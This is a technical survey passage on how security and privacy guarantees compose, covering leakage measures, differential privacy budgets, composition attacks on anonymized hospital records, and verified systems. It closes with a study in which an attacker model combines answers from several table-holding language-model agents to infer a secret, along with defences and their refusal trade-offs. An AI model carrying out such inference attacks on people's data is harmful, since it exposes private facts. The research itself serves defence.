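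Mutual information measures the leak as the average drop in the observer's uncertainty:

I(X; Y) = H(X) − H(X | Y),  where H(X) = −Σₓ p(x) log₂ p(x).

H(X | Y) is the average uncertainty that remains after seeing the output. If A suspects B and C equally, her uncertainty falls from 1 bit to 0.469 bits, so the biased coin leaks 0.531 bits.

Min-entropy leakage instead measures how much the output helps an observer who gets one guess. It is the logarithm of the ratio between the chance of guessing correctly with the output and without it:

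log₂ [ Σ_y maxₓ π[x] C[x, y] / maxₓ π[x] ].

A's chance of guessing correctly rises from 50% to 90%, which is a leak of log₂(0.9/0.5), or about 0.848 bits. A wider family of measures, g-leakage, includes other ways of scoring guesses, such as allowing several tries.

Both measures depend on the prior. Capacity removes this dependence by taking the worst case over all priors. For mutual information, this gives the Shannon capacity, which earlier sections used for Trojan horses. For min-entropy leakage, it gives the min-capacity, log₂ Σ_y maxₓ C[x, y].

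Issa, Wagner and Kamath (2018) reach the same formula in *An Operational Approach to Information Leakage* by asking the broader question of how much an output can help someone guess anything that depends on the secret, such as a password that affects the timing of keystrokes. If this quantity, called maximal leakage, is ℓ bits, the output multiplies the chance of a correct guess by at most 2^ℓ. Maximal leakage is never smaller than the Shannon capacity. For the 0.16-bit channel in McCullough's example, it is 0.32 bits.

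The choice of measure can change which system looks safer. Issa and colleagues repeat an example by Geoffrey Smith, here with a random 64-bit secret. One program prints the whole secret if it is divisible by 8 and prints 1 otherwise. Another always prints the first nine bits. By mutual information, the first program leaks slightly less, about 8.2 bits compared with 9. But it reveals the whole secret one time in eight, while the second always leaves 55 bits to guess. Maximal leakage reverses the ranking, with about 61 bits for the first program and 9 for the second.

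### A chain leaks no more than its tightest link

Suppose a secret X affects an intermediate value Y, which affects an output Z, and Z depends on X only through Y. Issa and colleagues prove that

L(X → Z) ≤ min{ L(X → Y), L(Y → Z) },

where L is the maximal leakage. The same bound holds for mutual information. If one stage passes on a bit correctly 90% of the time and the next does so 80% of the time, the final output matches the secret 74% of the time. The stages leak 0.85 and 0.68 bits separately, while the chain leaks only 0.57.

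For leakage under a fixed prior, one half of the bound can fail, because the two stages together can leak more than the second stage alone. Suppose a secret is one of four equally likely names, including Anna. The first stage reports whether the name is Anna, and the second repeats this report but gets it wrong 30% of the time. Even when the second stage prints *Anna*, the first stage is more likely to have reported *not Anna*. The output therefore never changes the best guess about the report, and the second stage has a min-entropy leakage of zero. But the output raises the chance of guessing the name from 25% to 35%. The second stage's min-capacity, 0.485 bits, does bound this leak.

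Ando and Guttman explain when each bound holds for a general class of measures that compare the observer's beliefs before and after seeing the output. If the measure is convex, meaning that mixing two distributions never gives a larger difference than the average of their separate differences, the chain leaks no more than its first link. If the leakage is also symmetric between source and observer, as mutual information is, the chain leaks no more than its second link either. Maximal leakage satisfies both bounds without being symmetric, so symmetry is not always necessary.

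The chain bound also gives a safe way to replace components. Espinoza Becerra (2014), in *Foundations of quantitative information flow*, proved that if channel A behaves like channel B followed by further processing, A never leaks more than B, for any prior and any of the usual measures. She also proved the converse for g-leakage, that if A leaks no more than B in every case, then A must behave like B followed by further processing. Kawamoto and colleagues show that the ordering still holds when channels run side by side with independent noise, so an analyst can replace a complicated component with a simpler, leakier one and still get a valid upper bound on the leakage.

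### Two observations of one secret

Now suppose an observer sees two outputs, Y₁ and Y₂, that both depend on the same secret X. Kawamoto and colleagues assume that the noise in the two channels is independent, so that once the secret is fixed, one output says nothing about the other:

p(y₁, y₂ | x) = p(y₁ | x) · p(y₂ | x).

Under this condition, the pair leaks at most the sum of the two leaks, measured in mutual information or in either kind of capacity. The proof for mutual information follows from an identity that holds with or without the condition:

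I(X; Y₁, Y₂) = I(X; Y₁) + I(X; Y₂) + I(Y₁; Y₂ | X) − I(Y₁; Y₂).

Independent noise makes the third term zero, and the last term can only reduce the total.

Adding up the leakage from each observation often overstates the total because two observations may reveal some of the same information. If the same cryptographer pays for two dinners and the biased coins are flipped anew, the two observations together leak 0.74 bits of mutual information, while the separate leakages sum to 1.06 bits. Measured by min-capacity, two dinners leak as much as one. The chance of a correct guess stays at 90% because the two observations cancel out when they disagree.

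Under a fixed prior, though, min-entropy leakage can exceed the sum of the individual leakages even with independent noise. Suppose A is already 90% sure that C paid. One clue against B makes B and C equally likely, so A has no reason to change her guess, and a single dinner leaks nothing. Two clues against B make her guess B instead. Observing both dinners therefore raises her chance of being right from 90% to 97.2%, a leakage of 0.11 bits.

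Kawamoto and colleagues give a corrected bound for such priors, but in this case it is 3.17 bits, more than the secret contains. They improve it by setting very unlikely secrets aside and adding the largest error this could cause. In one example, an observer sees ten outputs that depend on a secret with three possible values, one of which has a probability of 1%. The true leakage is 0.13 bits, the improved bound is 0.74 bits, and adding min-capacities gives a bound of 4.11 bits.

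A loose bound may still be the only practical one, because the table for a combined system grows exponentially with the number of components. Kawamoto and colleagues also tested their method on Crowds, a protocol that hides who sent a message by passing it through randomly chosen users. With 25 users, one of them corrupt, the full table became too large to use after five repetitions with the same sender, but they could still compute bounds for nine repetitions.

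### The shared key

With a fair coin, the bit that A hears is the secret XOR a random key. Suppose she also finds out how the coin landed:

| Secret s | Key r | First output, s ⊕ r | Second output, r |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Each output is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever the secret is, so each leaks zero bits under every measure above. Together they reveal the secret completely, because the secret is 0 when the outputs match and 1 when they differ. Kawamoto and colleagues use this example to show why the sum rule needs independent noise. In the identity, I(Y₁; Y₂ | X) is one bit, since anyone who knows the secret can work out one output from the other.

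Measuring leaks therefore doesn't restore composition by itself. Two certificates of zero leakage can both be correct and still say nothing about the pair. A different sum is always valid:

I(X; Y₁, Y₂) = I(X; Y₁) + I(X; Y₂ | Y₁).

The last term is how much the second output leaks to someone who has already seen the first, which is one bit in this example. Someone who tests the second component alone cannot calculate this term without knowing what the two components share.

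One alternative is to measure several links together. In Guttman's earlier work on networks, if every path from a source to an observer crosses a given set of links, what the source discloses on those links limits what it discloses to the observer. Ando and Guttman extend this idea from possibilities to amounts of information. The analyst has to measure the links jointly because each of the two outputs in the table would pass if tested alone.

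Another approach, in Makur and Singh's *Bounds on Maximal Leakage over Bayesian Networks* (2025), takes a map of which values depend on which, adds one node at a time, and subtracts part of the leakage that noise has already erased. Suppose one output and a hidden value each match a secret bit 60% of the time, and a second output matches the hidden value 60% of the time. Adding the leakages of the two output channels gives 0.53 bits, their bound gives 0.36, and the true figure is 0.26. The method works only for channels where the second-highest probability that any input gives each output, summed over all outputs, is at most 1. Channels with only two possible inputs, as in the example, always meet this condition. Makur and Singh relax it for secrets with four possible values.

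Alvim (2011), in *Formal Approaches to Information Hiding*, points out that in systems that exchange messages with their users, outputs may influence later secrets, as when a bidder reacts to the current price in an auction. The probability of an output given the secrets then depends on the prior, so no single table of these probabilities describes the system. Alvim models such systems as channels with memory and feedback, and measures their leakage by directed information, which counts the influence of secrets on outputs but not the reverse. McLean had similarly objected that deducibility security treated a low user's effect on high inputs as a leak.

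### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits what the published results of a database analysis reveal about any one person. Cynthia Dwork, Frank McSherry, Kobbi Nissim and Adam Smith introduced it in 2006. Two databases are neighbours if they differ only in one person's data. A randomized program M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for all neighbours D and D′ and every set S of outputs,

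Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0, one person's data can make a result at most 10.5% more likely. A common way to achieve this for a count is to add random noise from the Laplace distribution with an average size of 1/ε, so the published count is off by about ten on average.

Alvim shows that exact answers can reveal one person's data even when every question concerns a large group. An analyst can ask how many people have a disease, and then how many people not named X have it. Subtracting the second answer from the first reveals whether X has the disease. Adding noise to the answers prevents this, but an analyst who can repeat a question without limit can average the noise away. Any guarantee must therefore weaken as the number of answers grows.

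The value of δ must be very small. A program that publishes each person's full record with probability δ satisfies the definition even with ε = 0. If the database contains a million people and δ is one in a million, it exposes one person per run on average. Murtagh and Vadhan (2015), in *The Complexity of Computing the Optimal Composition of Differential Privacy*, suggest values such as 2⁻³⁰, about one in a billion.

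### Adding up a hundred queries

Suppose an analyst asks k questions, choosing each one after seeing the previous answers. If every answer is (ε, δ)-differentially private, basic composition guarantees that all k answers together are (kε, kδ)-differentially private. When δ is zero, this follows because the probability of a series of answers is the product of each answer's probability given the earlier ones. Changing one person's data multiplies each of these probabilities by at most e^ε, so it multiplies their product by at most e^(kε). If the values of ε differ, the total is their sum, which is why people speak of a privacy budget.

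Dwork, Guy Rothblum and Salil Vadhan proved a lower total in 2010. Their advanced composition theorem allows an extra δ̃ and gives (ε̃, kδ + δ̃)-differential privacy, where

ε̃ = kε(e^ε − 1) + ε √(2k ln(1/δ̃)).

For 100 queries with ε = 0.1, δ = 0 and δ̃ = 10⁻⁶, the first term is 1.05 and the second is 5.26, so the total is about 6.3 instead of the 10 from adding the ε values.

To see why the total can be lower, suppose each answer is a single bit that correctly indicates whether Alice is in the database 52.5% of the time. A correct bit is e^0.1 times as likely as it would be if the truth were the opposite, so it adds 0.1 to the evidence about Alice, and a wrong bit subtracts 0.1. The evidence from 100 bits averages 0.5, with a standard deviation of 1, and reaches 10 only if every bit is correct, which has a probability of about 10⁻²⁸. The extra δ̃ covers the rare runs in which far more bits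 than usual are correct, and without it the bound cannot be lower than 10.

| Method | Total ε | Total δ | e^ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic composition | 10 | 0 | about 22,000 |
| Advanced composition | 6.3 | one in a million | about 550 |
| Optimal composition | 4.8 | one in a million | about 120 |

For fewer than 35 such queries, basic composition gives a lower ε than the advanced formula.

### Optimal composition

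Kairouz, Oh and Viswanath (2013), in *The Composition Theorem for Differential Privacy*, found exactly how weak the combined guarantee can be. They treat the analyst as someone testing whether Alice is in the database, who can raise a false alarm when she is absent or miss her when she is present. For a single answer with ε = 0.1 and δ = 0, the two error rates cannot both be below 47.5%.

They prove that a program much like the one that prints 52.5%-correct bits is the worst case. For any two neighbouring databases, someone who has its output can imitate every other program with the same ε and δ. After k uses, the combined system is therefore

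((k − 2i)ε, 1 − (1 − δ)^k (1 − δᵢ))-differentially private

for every whole number i from 0 to k/2, where

δᵢ = Σ_{ℓ=0}^{i−1} (k choose ℓ) (e^((k−ℓ)ε) − e^((k−2i+ℓ)ε)) / (1 + e^ε)^k.

In the example of 100 queries, i = 26 gives ε = 4.8 with a δ of about 0.8 in a million. The guarantees for the other values of i also hold, and some are more reassuring. For i = 50, ε is zero and δ is about 0.38, so an analyst who starts with even odds can be right about Alice at most 69% of the time after 100 queries, compared with 52.5% after one. The pair (4.8, 10⁻⁶) describes only the rare runs in which the evidence is unusually strong.

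The calculation is easy when all the queries have the same ε, because the result depends only on how many answers point each way. When the values differ, it also depends on which answers point each way. Murtagh and Vadhan give an exact formula for this case, but it has a term for each subset of the queries, and 100 queries have about 10³⁰ subsets. They prove that the problem is #P-complete, which makes it as hard as counting the solutions to a logical formula, so a fast exact method almost certainly does not exist.

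A polynomial-time algorithm can get as close to the exact answer as the user wants. One tool uses it to help researchers divide a privacy budget among the statistics they want to publish. The difficulty of computing the exact answer is therefore less serious in practice than it sounds.

The optimal bound is the lowest total that anyone can prove from ε and δ alone. *Composition of Differential Privacy & Privacy Amplification by Subsampling* (2022) explains that someone who knows the distribution of each program's privacy loss can combine those distributions to prove a lower total. A certificate that states only ε and δ omits these distributions.

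### Interleaved conversations

The theorems above assume that each program gives one answer and then stops. Many private programs instead answer a series of questions and remember earlier ones. An analyst might query several of these programs at once and use an answer from one to choose the next question for another. Since GNI fails when messages pass back and forth between machines, it was not obvious that privacy budgets would still add up.

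In *Concurrent Composition of Differential Privacy* (2021), Vadhan and Wang proved that when δ is zero, interleaved conversations have the same optimal bound as programs that each answer once. Lyu's *Composition Theorems for Interactive Differential Privacy* (2022) described the corresponding problem for programs with a positive δ. *Adaptive Privacy Composition for Accuracy-first Mechanisms* (2023) states the general theorem that any number of interactive programs running on the same data satisfy the optimal bound for sequential composition, in whatever order the analyst questions them.

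The definition of concurrent composition rules out any communication between the programs except through the analyst. The guarantee already covers everything the analyst sees, including whatever the analyst carries from one program to another. The theorem therefore covers feedback through the analyst but not hidden feedback like that between the counting machines.

### Anonymized releases that overlap

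Before differential privacy, k-anonymity was a popular way to protect published records. The publisher blurs details such as age and postcode until every record matches at least k − 1 others on those details. Sensitive facts, such as a diagnosis, remain exact.

Ganta, Kasiviswanathan and Smith (2008), in *Composition Attacks and Auxiliary Information in Data Privacy*, describe two hospitals that publish such records independently. Alice is 28 and has visited both. Her employer knows this, along with her postcode, and looks for the groups that match her:

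| Hospital | k | Diagnoses in Alice's group |
|---|---|---|
| First | 4 | AIDS, heart disease, viral infection (two patients) |
| Second | 6 | AIDS, flu, tuberculosis (two patients), cancer (two patients) |

Only AIDS appears in both groups, so the employer learns Alice's diagnosis. Larger groups make this less likely, but even two groups of a thousand people each can have only one diagnosis in common. No formula can therefore derive a guarantee for both releases together from the two values of k. *Differential Privacy Overview and Fundamental Techniques* (2024) gives this as one of the main reasons for using stronger definitions.

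Ganta and colleagues tested the attack on two census databases. From each, they drew two samples that shared 5,000 people, anonymized the samples separately with k = 5, and treated occupation as the secret. The attack revealed the exact occupation of about 12% of the shared people in the first database and about 60% in the second. It narrowed the possible occupations to four or fewer for more than 60% of the shared people in the first and about 95% in the second. These figures assume the attacker can always find each person's group. For one anonymization method, a simple rule found the correct group about 70% of the time.

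Two stricter versions, ℓ-diversity and t-closeness, limit which sensitive values a group may contain. They reduced the damage but did not prevent it, and much of the data's detail was lost. In the second database, the average group grew from 45 people to about 450 under ℓ-diversity and 1,300 under t-closeness. Ganta and colleagues note, however, that the designers of these methods had not meant them for several independent releases.

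Differential privacy protects people in such situations. An observer reaches nearly the same conclusions from a differentially private release whether or not it includes Alice's data, regardless of what the observer already knows. Ganta and colleagues prove that this remains true when δ is small but positive. If one hospital publishes k-anonymous records and the other uses differential privacy, the differentially private release adds only a small amount to what the employer can learn, but it cannot undo the harm from the k-anonymous release.

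### When privacy budgets add

The composition theorems cover different databases as well as repeated questions about one database, so the budgets of the two hospitals would add up even if neither knew about the other. They rely on these conditions:

- **Every program must meet its guarantee in the worst case.** The limit has to hold for all neighbouring databases and after any earlier answers. An average over likely databases is not enough, just as a min-entropy leakage of zero under one prior was not.
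- **Every program must use fresh randomness.** Suppose a database adds the same noise to the number of people with a disease and to the number not named X who have it. Each answer is differentially private by itself, but subtracting one from the other removes the noise and reveals whether X is ill. This is the shared key again.
- **Programs must not communicate out of the analyst's sight.** If they do, someone has to analyse them together as a single program.
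- **The guarantees must protect the same unit.** If a guarantee covers one record and Alice has five, her ε is five times as large.

Someone also has to track the releases, because the theorems give a total bound for any list of them but do not prevent an organization from publishing another. Ganta and colleagues point out that it is hard to keep track of everyone who holds data about a person.

If these conditions hold, connecting or repeating private programs weakens the guarantee with each use but never destroys it all at once. Espinoza Becerra similarly treats secrecy as a resource that a system gradually consumes. To keep the total ε at 1 over 100 counts, basic composition allows 0.01 for each, so each published count is off by about 100 on average. Advanced composition, with a δ̃ of one in a million, allows about 0.018 and reduces the average error to about 54. An error of that size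 hardly matters in a count of a million people, but it makes a count of the patients on one hospital ward useless.

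## Proving a whole system secure from its parts

Many security properties carry over from components to the whole system only under certain conditions. Engineers can often prove something about the whole if they know how the components are connected or what each one needs from the others. A component certificate is a finding that one system, examined by itself, has a stated security property. It supports such a proof only where the component's surroundings meet the conditions.

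### Restricting who may communicate

In *Using Architecture to Reason About Information Security*, Chong and van der Meyden (2018) derive guarantees from a diagram of which parts of a system may send information to which others. Each part is a domain, such as a user, a program or a file, and u ↣ v means that information may flow from u to v. The relation need not be transitive. For example, a high user may send documents to a censor, and the censor may send documents to a low user, even if the high user may not send anything directly to the low user.

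The definition limits what each domain may know. Suppose the actions α have taken place and domain v now performs action a. The information that u is permitted to have, written ta_u, changes as follows:

- If v ↣ u, then ta_u(αa) = (ta_u(α), ta_v(α), a).
- Otherwise, ta_u(αa) = ta_u(α).

An action by v conveys at most the fact that it happened and whatever information v was permitted to have at the time. A machine complies with the architecture if u observes the same thing after any two sequences of actions that give u the same permitted information.

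One example is a design with two databases, one high and one low, each with its own user and files. The high database may read the low files, but the design allows no information to flow from the high side to the low side. The low user's permitted information therefore never includes a high action, and nothing the high user does can affect what the low user sees. The proof uses no facts about the databases' code, so the result holds even if either database contains a Trojan horse. Only the operating system that enforces the permitted flows needs to be trusted.

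Arrows can also carry labels that restrict what may pass. For example, the arrow from the censor to the low user might allow only approved documents. An engineer then has to prove that the censor sends only what the label allows, and the system-wide guarantee follows for every system with that architecture.

Feedback does not undermine this reasoning, because the machines are deterministic and cannot use unpredictable extra messages to hide a secret. A diagram of the two counting machines would need arrows from the high users to each machine and from each machine to the low observer. The labels would have to allow printed words that depend on secret messages, so the design would explicitly permit the leak.

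The US Air Force's MILS initiative (Multiple Independent Levels of Security and Safety) proposes to build systems this way in two stages. Designers first choose an architecture and the local rules for trusted components. They then show that the shared hardware enforces the architecture's arrows. One way to enforce them is with a separation kernel, a small operating system that divides one computer into isolated partitions and controls the channels between them. Chong and van der Meyden prove that, in a model based on access control, checking the access settings and verifying the trusted components is enough.

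All of this assumes the diagram shows every channel. Suppose the two databases run on one processor and share its cache, a small, fast memory. A Trojan horse in the high database can fill the cache to slow down the low database, and an accomplice can read the signal by timing queries. Chong and van der Meyden write that no covert channel can violate their guarantees, but that claim applies only to systems that comply with their model, which does not include how long steps take.

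### Writing down what a component relies on

Engineers can also write down assumptions and guarantees for whole components, as they do for threads. Secure Computing Corporation's *DTOS Composability Study* (1997) did this for a secure operating system. Each component's specification lists the changes it may make (*guar*) and the changes by others that it can tolerate (*rely*). If the components stay within these limits, the combined system has every property proved for any one of them. The aim was to let engineers replace a component without repeating the whole analysis.

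This works for trace properties, but GNI is not one. Datta, Franklin and colleagues argue in *On Adversary Models and Compositional Security* that safety properties, which rule out something bad in each trace, can express or approximate most security goals, including information flow. But the approximation can leave gaps. Even if Mallory's program is proved never to read a secret file, another program could read it and signal its contents to Mallory.

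One method of proving a whole system secure starts with local properties, which concern the actions of a single program and remain true whatever else runs. Suppose program B never acknowledges a message before receiving it. An acknowledgement reaching program A proves that B received the message only if nobody can forge B's identity. If a third program can forge it, A may receive a false acknowledgement even though A and B both work as specified.

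Programs can also rely on each other for security without making the proof circular. Suppose only Alice and Bob have permission to change other users' permissions, and their programs never grant this power to anyone. Then nobody else can ever obtain it, because the first person to do so would have to get it from Alice or Bob. The proof holds whatever other programs run on the system, provided that permissions change only when a user with this power changes them.

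Datta and colleagues found a real case in which such an assumption became false. Many computers contain a Trusted Platform Module, a tamper-resistant chip that can help prove to a remote party which software the computer has loaded. Before loading the next program, each program records a fingerprint of it in registers that software can add to but not erase. The chip signs the registers, and the remote party compares the fingerprints with a list of approved programs.

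This is secure, assuming that only software with a recorded fingerprint can add to the registers. The original hardware standard ensured this, but a later extension added an instruction called *latelaunch*, which starts an unrecorded program with full access to the chip. That program can add fingerprints of approved software that never ran, and the remote party cannot detect this. Datta and colleagues discovered the attack when they tried to prove that every instruction preserved this assumption and the proof failed for *latelaunch*. The older protocol had not changed, so it would still have passed a new test against its original specification.

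### Cuts in a network

In *A Cut Principle for Information Flow*, Guttman and Rowe (2015) consider networks of locations joined by one-way channels. A cut between a secret source and an observer is a set of channels that every route between them crosses, ignoring the channels' direction. Direction is ignored because sender and receiver take part in a message at the same moment, so a receiver's refusal can inform the sender. If someone who watches the cut can learn nothing about the source, neither can the observer beyond it.

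Here, learning nothing means that any possible behaviour at the source can occur together with any possible observation. The proof combines two runs of the network:

1. Choose any possible source behaviour s and any possible observation o.
2. Some run of the network produces o. Let c be everything that crosses the cut in that run.
3. Since the cut reveals nothing about the source, another run combines s with c.
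4. Take the source's side from the second run and the observer's side from the first. The two sides agree on c, so they fit together, and the result contains both s and o.

Messages may cross the cut in both directions, because c records all of them and neither side has to correct anything. The drawback, as with Ando and Guttman's leakage measurements, is that someone must examine all the channels in the cut together. For example, the outputs of the two counting machines form a cut only as a pair.

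The principle also covers systems that must reveal some information. A blur operator groups source behaviours that the observer must not be able to tell apart. If one behaviour in a group is consistent with an observation, every other behaviour in the group must be too. Suppose three people vote at a polling station, two for a proposal and one against, and the ballot box sends only the totals to the election commission. The group contains all three ways the people could have cast those votes.

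Any limit of this kind that holds at the cut also holds beyond it. An observer farther away cannot see exactly what crossed the cut, so their list of possible source behaviours combines the lists for every c consistent with what they saw. Each list contains only whole groups, so the combined list does too. The commission can therefore add up results from hundreds of polling stations without reducing anyone's anonymity at the first. Engineers can also replace everything beyond the cut without repeating the proof, provided the possible behaviour at the cut stays the same. Guttman and Rowe report that a colleague confirmed the main theorems in the proof checker PVS, for runs in which all events occur in a single order.

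In another example, two routers act as a firewall between a company's networks and the internet. They let out only packets that meet certain rules. The analysis assumes that computers inside generate packets independently, so none of them copies secret data into a permitted packet. If a Trojan horse hides a secret in an ordinary web request, the firewall lets the request out, as specified. Guttman and Rowe acknowledge this and say firewalls were not designed to solve the problem.

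### A social network with verified secrecy

Social networks also have to reveal some information, and who may see it changes as users add and remove friends. Bounded-deducibility security can express such rules. Popescu, Bauereiss and Lammich (2021), in *Bounded-Deducibility Security*, write O(t) for the observations in a trace t and S(t) for its secrets. A relation B, the bound, specifies which alternative secrets the observer must be unable to rule out. A trigger T describes events that end the protection. A system is secure if:

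for every trace t in which T never occurs, and every s′ with B(S(t), s′), there is a trace t′ with O(t′) = O(t) and S(t′) = s′.

If B relates all secrets to each other and T never occurs, this is deducibility security.

Bauereiß, Pesenti Gritti and colleagues, in *CoSMeDis*, used the definition to verify a social network that runs on any number of separate servers, or nodes. Users can share posts with friends on their own node and on others. The proofs, which the Isabelle proof assistant checked, consider observers on every node who pool what they see:

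| Secret | What the observers may learn |
|---|---|
| Content of a post | Versions written while one of them had legitimate access, and the last version before that |
| Whether two users of a node are friends | Changes made while one of them was a friend of either user or the node's administrator, and the last change before that |
| Friend requests between two users of a node | That accepted requests existed, under the same conditions |

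A separate theorem covers friendships between users on different nodes. Someone who watches the network may learn that a user has a friend on a particular node, but not who that friend is.

To derive these results from proofs about single nodes, Bauereiß and colleagues needed a composition theorem with four main conditions:

- When a sending step and a receiving step match, their secrets and observations also match.
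- The observations and secrets of two such steps contain enough detail to determine whether the steps match.
- The observer can see every communication between nodes, though its secret content may be hidden.
- Only one node can create the secret in question, and other nodes can obtain it only through communication.

The second and third conditions give the imagined attacker extra power. For CoSMeDis, the attacker sees all traffic between nodes except the content of the protected post. A proof against this attacker also holds against weaker ones. It also prevents the problem that broke GNI, because a node cannot hide a secret by sending an extra message that nobody sees. Bauereiß and colleagues note that this corresponds to the simplest case of Mantel's zipping lemma.

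The fourth condition deals with timing. Suppose node A creates a secret before a public exchange with node B, and B creates its own secret after the exchange. A's secret must then come first. But the definition does not record when secrets occur relative to observations, so it may require an alternative in which B's secret comes first, and no joint trace has that order. This conflict cannot arise if the secrets have a single source.

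This condition excludes documents that users on several nodes edit independently. One solution is to send every change back to the node that owns the document, which merges and distributes the changes. *Compositional BD Security* (Bauereiss and Popescu, 2026) also includes a machine-checked theorem for combining several sources of secrets that are independent in a precise sense.

Most of the work went into proofs about individual nodes. For each property, the proof for the node that creates the secret averaged about 1,500 lines, while checking the conditions for composition took about 150 lines and was almost entirely automatic. The project took four person-months, in addition to the three spent on the original single-server version.

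The theorem requires every node to satisfy its own policy. Suppose Alice shares a private post with Bob, whose node's operator has altered the software to show private posts to everybody. Alice's node still behaves as proved, but her post is public. Even on an unaltered node, the proofs cover only the core program, not the web layer around it, which could mix up two users' sessions. CoCon, a conference management system built and verified in the same way, had a critical bug in its unverified web layer.

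The guarantee is also possibilistic, so the theorem does not rule out inferences about what is likely. For example, an attacker who notices that two users often update their posts at nearly the same time may suspect that they are friends.

### Security in any surroundings

In cryptography, Ran Canetti's universal composability, introduced in 2001, counts a protocol as secure only if it stays secure in any surroundings. This matters in a sealed-bid auction, for example, where Alice and Bob each publish a commitment, an encoding that hides a bid but prevents its author from changing it, and reveal their bids later. Some commitment schemes meet both requirements yet let Bob turn Alice's commitment into one for a bid a dollar higher, without knowing her bid. When she reveals her bid, he uses the information she publishes to reveal his.

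Canetti's definition compares a real protocol π with an ideal version in which a trusted party F does the job, here by collecting the bids and announcing them later. A program called the environment, Z, represents everything else that might be running. It supplies the inputs, sees the outputs and exchanges messages with the attacker throughout. The protocol is secure if

∀A ∃S ∀Z :  REAL(π, A, Z) ≈ IDEAL(F, S, Z).

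For every attacker A on the real protocol, there must be an attacker S, called the simulator, on the ideal version, such that no efficient environment can tell the real protocol under A from the ideal version under S with more than a negligible advantage. The copied bid fails this test because, in the ideal version, Bob has to give the trusted party an actual number before he learns Alice's, so he cannot always bid a dollar more.

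Designers can therefore prove a larger system secure with the trusted party in it, then replace the trusted party with the protocol. This replacement is safe because the rest of the system is one of the environments the definition covers. *The IITM Model*, a related framework, has one composition theorem for a fixed number of systems and another for unlimited copies of the same system.

The drawback is that many protocols, including those for two-party commitments, cannot meet the definition without outside help. Canetti and Marc Fischlin proved the result for commitments in 2001. If Alice cheats, the simulator has to work out her bid from her messages and give it to the trusted party. If it could do this without any special advantage, a dishonest Bob could use the same method to read an honest Alice's bid.

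A common solution is a public random string that no participant chose. The simulator may generate this string itself and keep a hidden key that opens the commitments, an advantage Bob lacks. But if Bob's company generates the real string and keeps such a key, Bob can read Alice's bid before making his own. The basic composition theorem assumes that separate runs of a protocol share no strings or keys, so reusing a string or key across runs requires a further theorem.

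### Products built from certified parts

Buyers of security products more often rely on the Common Criteria (2022), an international standard under which laboratories evaluate products and national authorities certify them. Each certificate covers a product in a specified configuration, under written assumptions about its surroundings, such as that its administrators are trustworthy. Connecting two certified products does not automatically produce a certified system, as was also the case with network accreditation in the 1980s.

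atsec's *CC 2022 Transition* (2023), from a company that evaluates products, lists two sets of requirements for combined products, one carried over from the previous version of the standard and one new to it. It also describes layered composition, in which a dependent component uses functions of a base component. The base must be independent of the dependent component, which may not modify it.

The older Common Criteria packages for composed products suit cases in which the evaluator has little access to the base's design. The evaluator relies on the base's earlier evaluation instead of repeating it. They compare what the dependent component needs with what that evaluation covered, test the combined product, and look for weaknesses that the combination creates or that have been found since. Because evaluators know so little about the base, even the strictest of these packages covers only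 attackers in the lower half of the standard's scale of ability.

The new package formalizes a practice from the smart-card industry, where one company's software runs on another company's certified chip. The laboratory that evaluated the chip passes on a report, so the card's evaluator can rely on the report's findings about the hardware. The evaluator still has to check that the software follows the chip maker's security instructions, and then tries to attack the finished card.

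The chip's certificate applies only if the software follows those instructions. Suppose they require the software to test the chip's random number generator at startup, but the software skips the test. If the generator fails, the card may create keys that an attacker can guess, even though the chip's certificate was correct.

Layering lets only one component depend on the other, but information can still flow both ways, because the dependent component sends requests and the base replies. The pattern of these requests and replies can therefore reveal a secret even if the base performs every certified function correctly. The evaluator of the combined product has to find such leaks, since neither component's certificate covers them.

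## Leaks measured in groups of language-model agents

A language-model agent is a program in which a language model chooses the steps. It can read documents, call software tools and send messages to people or other agents. Companies increasingly divide one task among several agents, each with its own data. Nobody can list all the traces such an agent might produce, which makes the composition theorems hard to apply, so researchers mostly measure leaks by experiment.

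A group of agents can leak a secret in two ways. In pooling, each agent reveals a fact that is harmless on its own, and somebody combines the facts, as Alice's employer did with the two hospitals' records. The agents don't need to communicate for this to happen. In a leak caused by interaction, the exchange between the agents changes what they output, as it did with the counting machines.

One can test whether the link between agents causes a leak by cutting the link and seeing whether the leak remains. Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, recommend comparisons of this kind after surveying 197 works on multi-agent security. They warn that it is easy to mistake a failure seen in a group for one the group caused. They also describe a middle case, in which the leak exists without the link but the link makes it worse.

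### A secret split across several tables

*The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts* (Patil, Stengel-Eskin and Bansal, 2025) defines compositional privacy leakage as the disclosure of a secret that no single agent reveals but that an attacker can infer by combining several agents' answers, each harmless by itself. The secret is s* = g(Sᴬ), where Sᴬ is everything the attacker knows, including background knowledge and the answers so far, and g is the way the attacker combines it.

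In one example, three agents each hold a table. The first matches customer numbers to names, the second matches customer numbers to purchases, and the third contains insurance claims. An attacker who questions all three agents learns that a customer named John has no diagnosed heart condition but has bought a blood pressure monitor and a cholesterol test. The attacker can then infer that John is probably worried about his heart, which none of the tables records.

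The experiment used 119 synthetic scenarios. Some combinations of the agents' answers revealed a secret, while others led to a harmless conclusion that also required answers from several agents. Each agent knew what kind of data the others held, but not the data itself. The attacker, a Qwen3-32B model, received a correct plan of whom to ask for what and then asked one question at a time. The results therefore show how much the agents reveal to an attacker who already knows which agents to ask and what to ask them for.

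Patil and colleagues compared six ways of instructing the defending agents:

- **Plain reasoning:** the agent thinks step by step about its own table.
- **Sensitive list:** it also knows which combinations of facts are sensitive.
- **List and history:** it also considers earlier questions.
- **Theory of mind:** it also estimates what the questioner knows and wants to find out.
- **Self-voting:** it votes several times on whether to answer, and refuses if any vote is against.
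- **Collaborative consensus:** the agents share their records of questions and answers, then vote, and one vote against is enough to refuse.

The first figure in each cell is the percentage of secrets the attacker failed to obtain, and the second is the percentage of harmless tasks that succeeded.

| Defence | Qwen3-32B | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain reasoning | 31.1 / 68.9 | 34.1 / 65.9 | 70.5 / 63.6 |
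| Sensitive list | 35.8 / 76.4 | 33.7 / 67.3 | 75.9 / 64.4 |
| List and history | 29.8 / 64.4 | 39.1 / 73.9 | 92.1 / 64.0 |
| Theory of mind | 88.8 / 57.1 | 96.6 / 52.9 | 94.2 / 61.6 |
| Self-voting | 97.1 / 57.4 | 92.7 / 61.0 | 81.1 / 65.6 |
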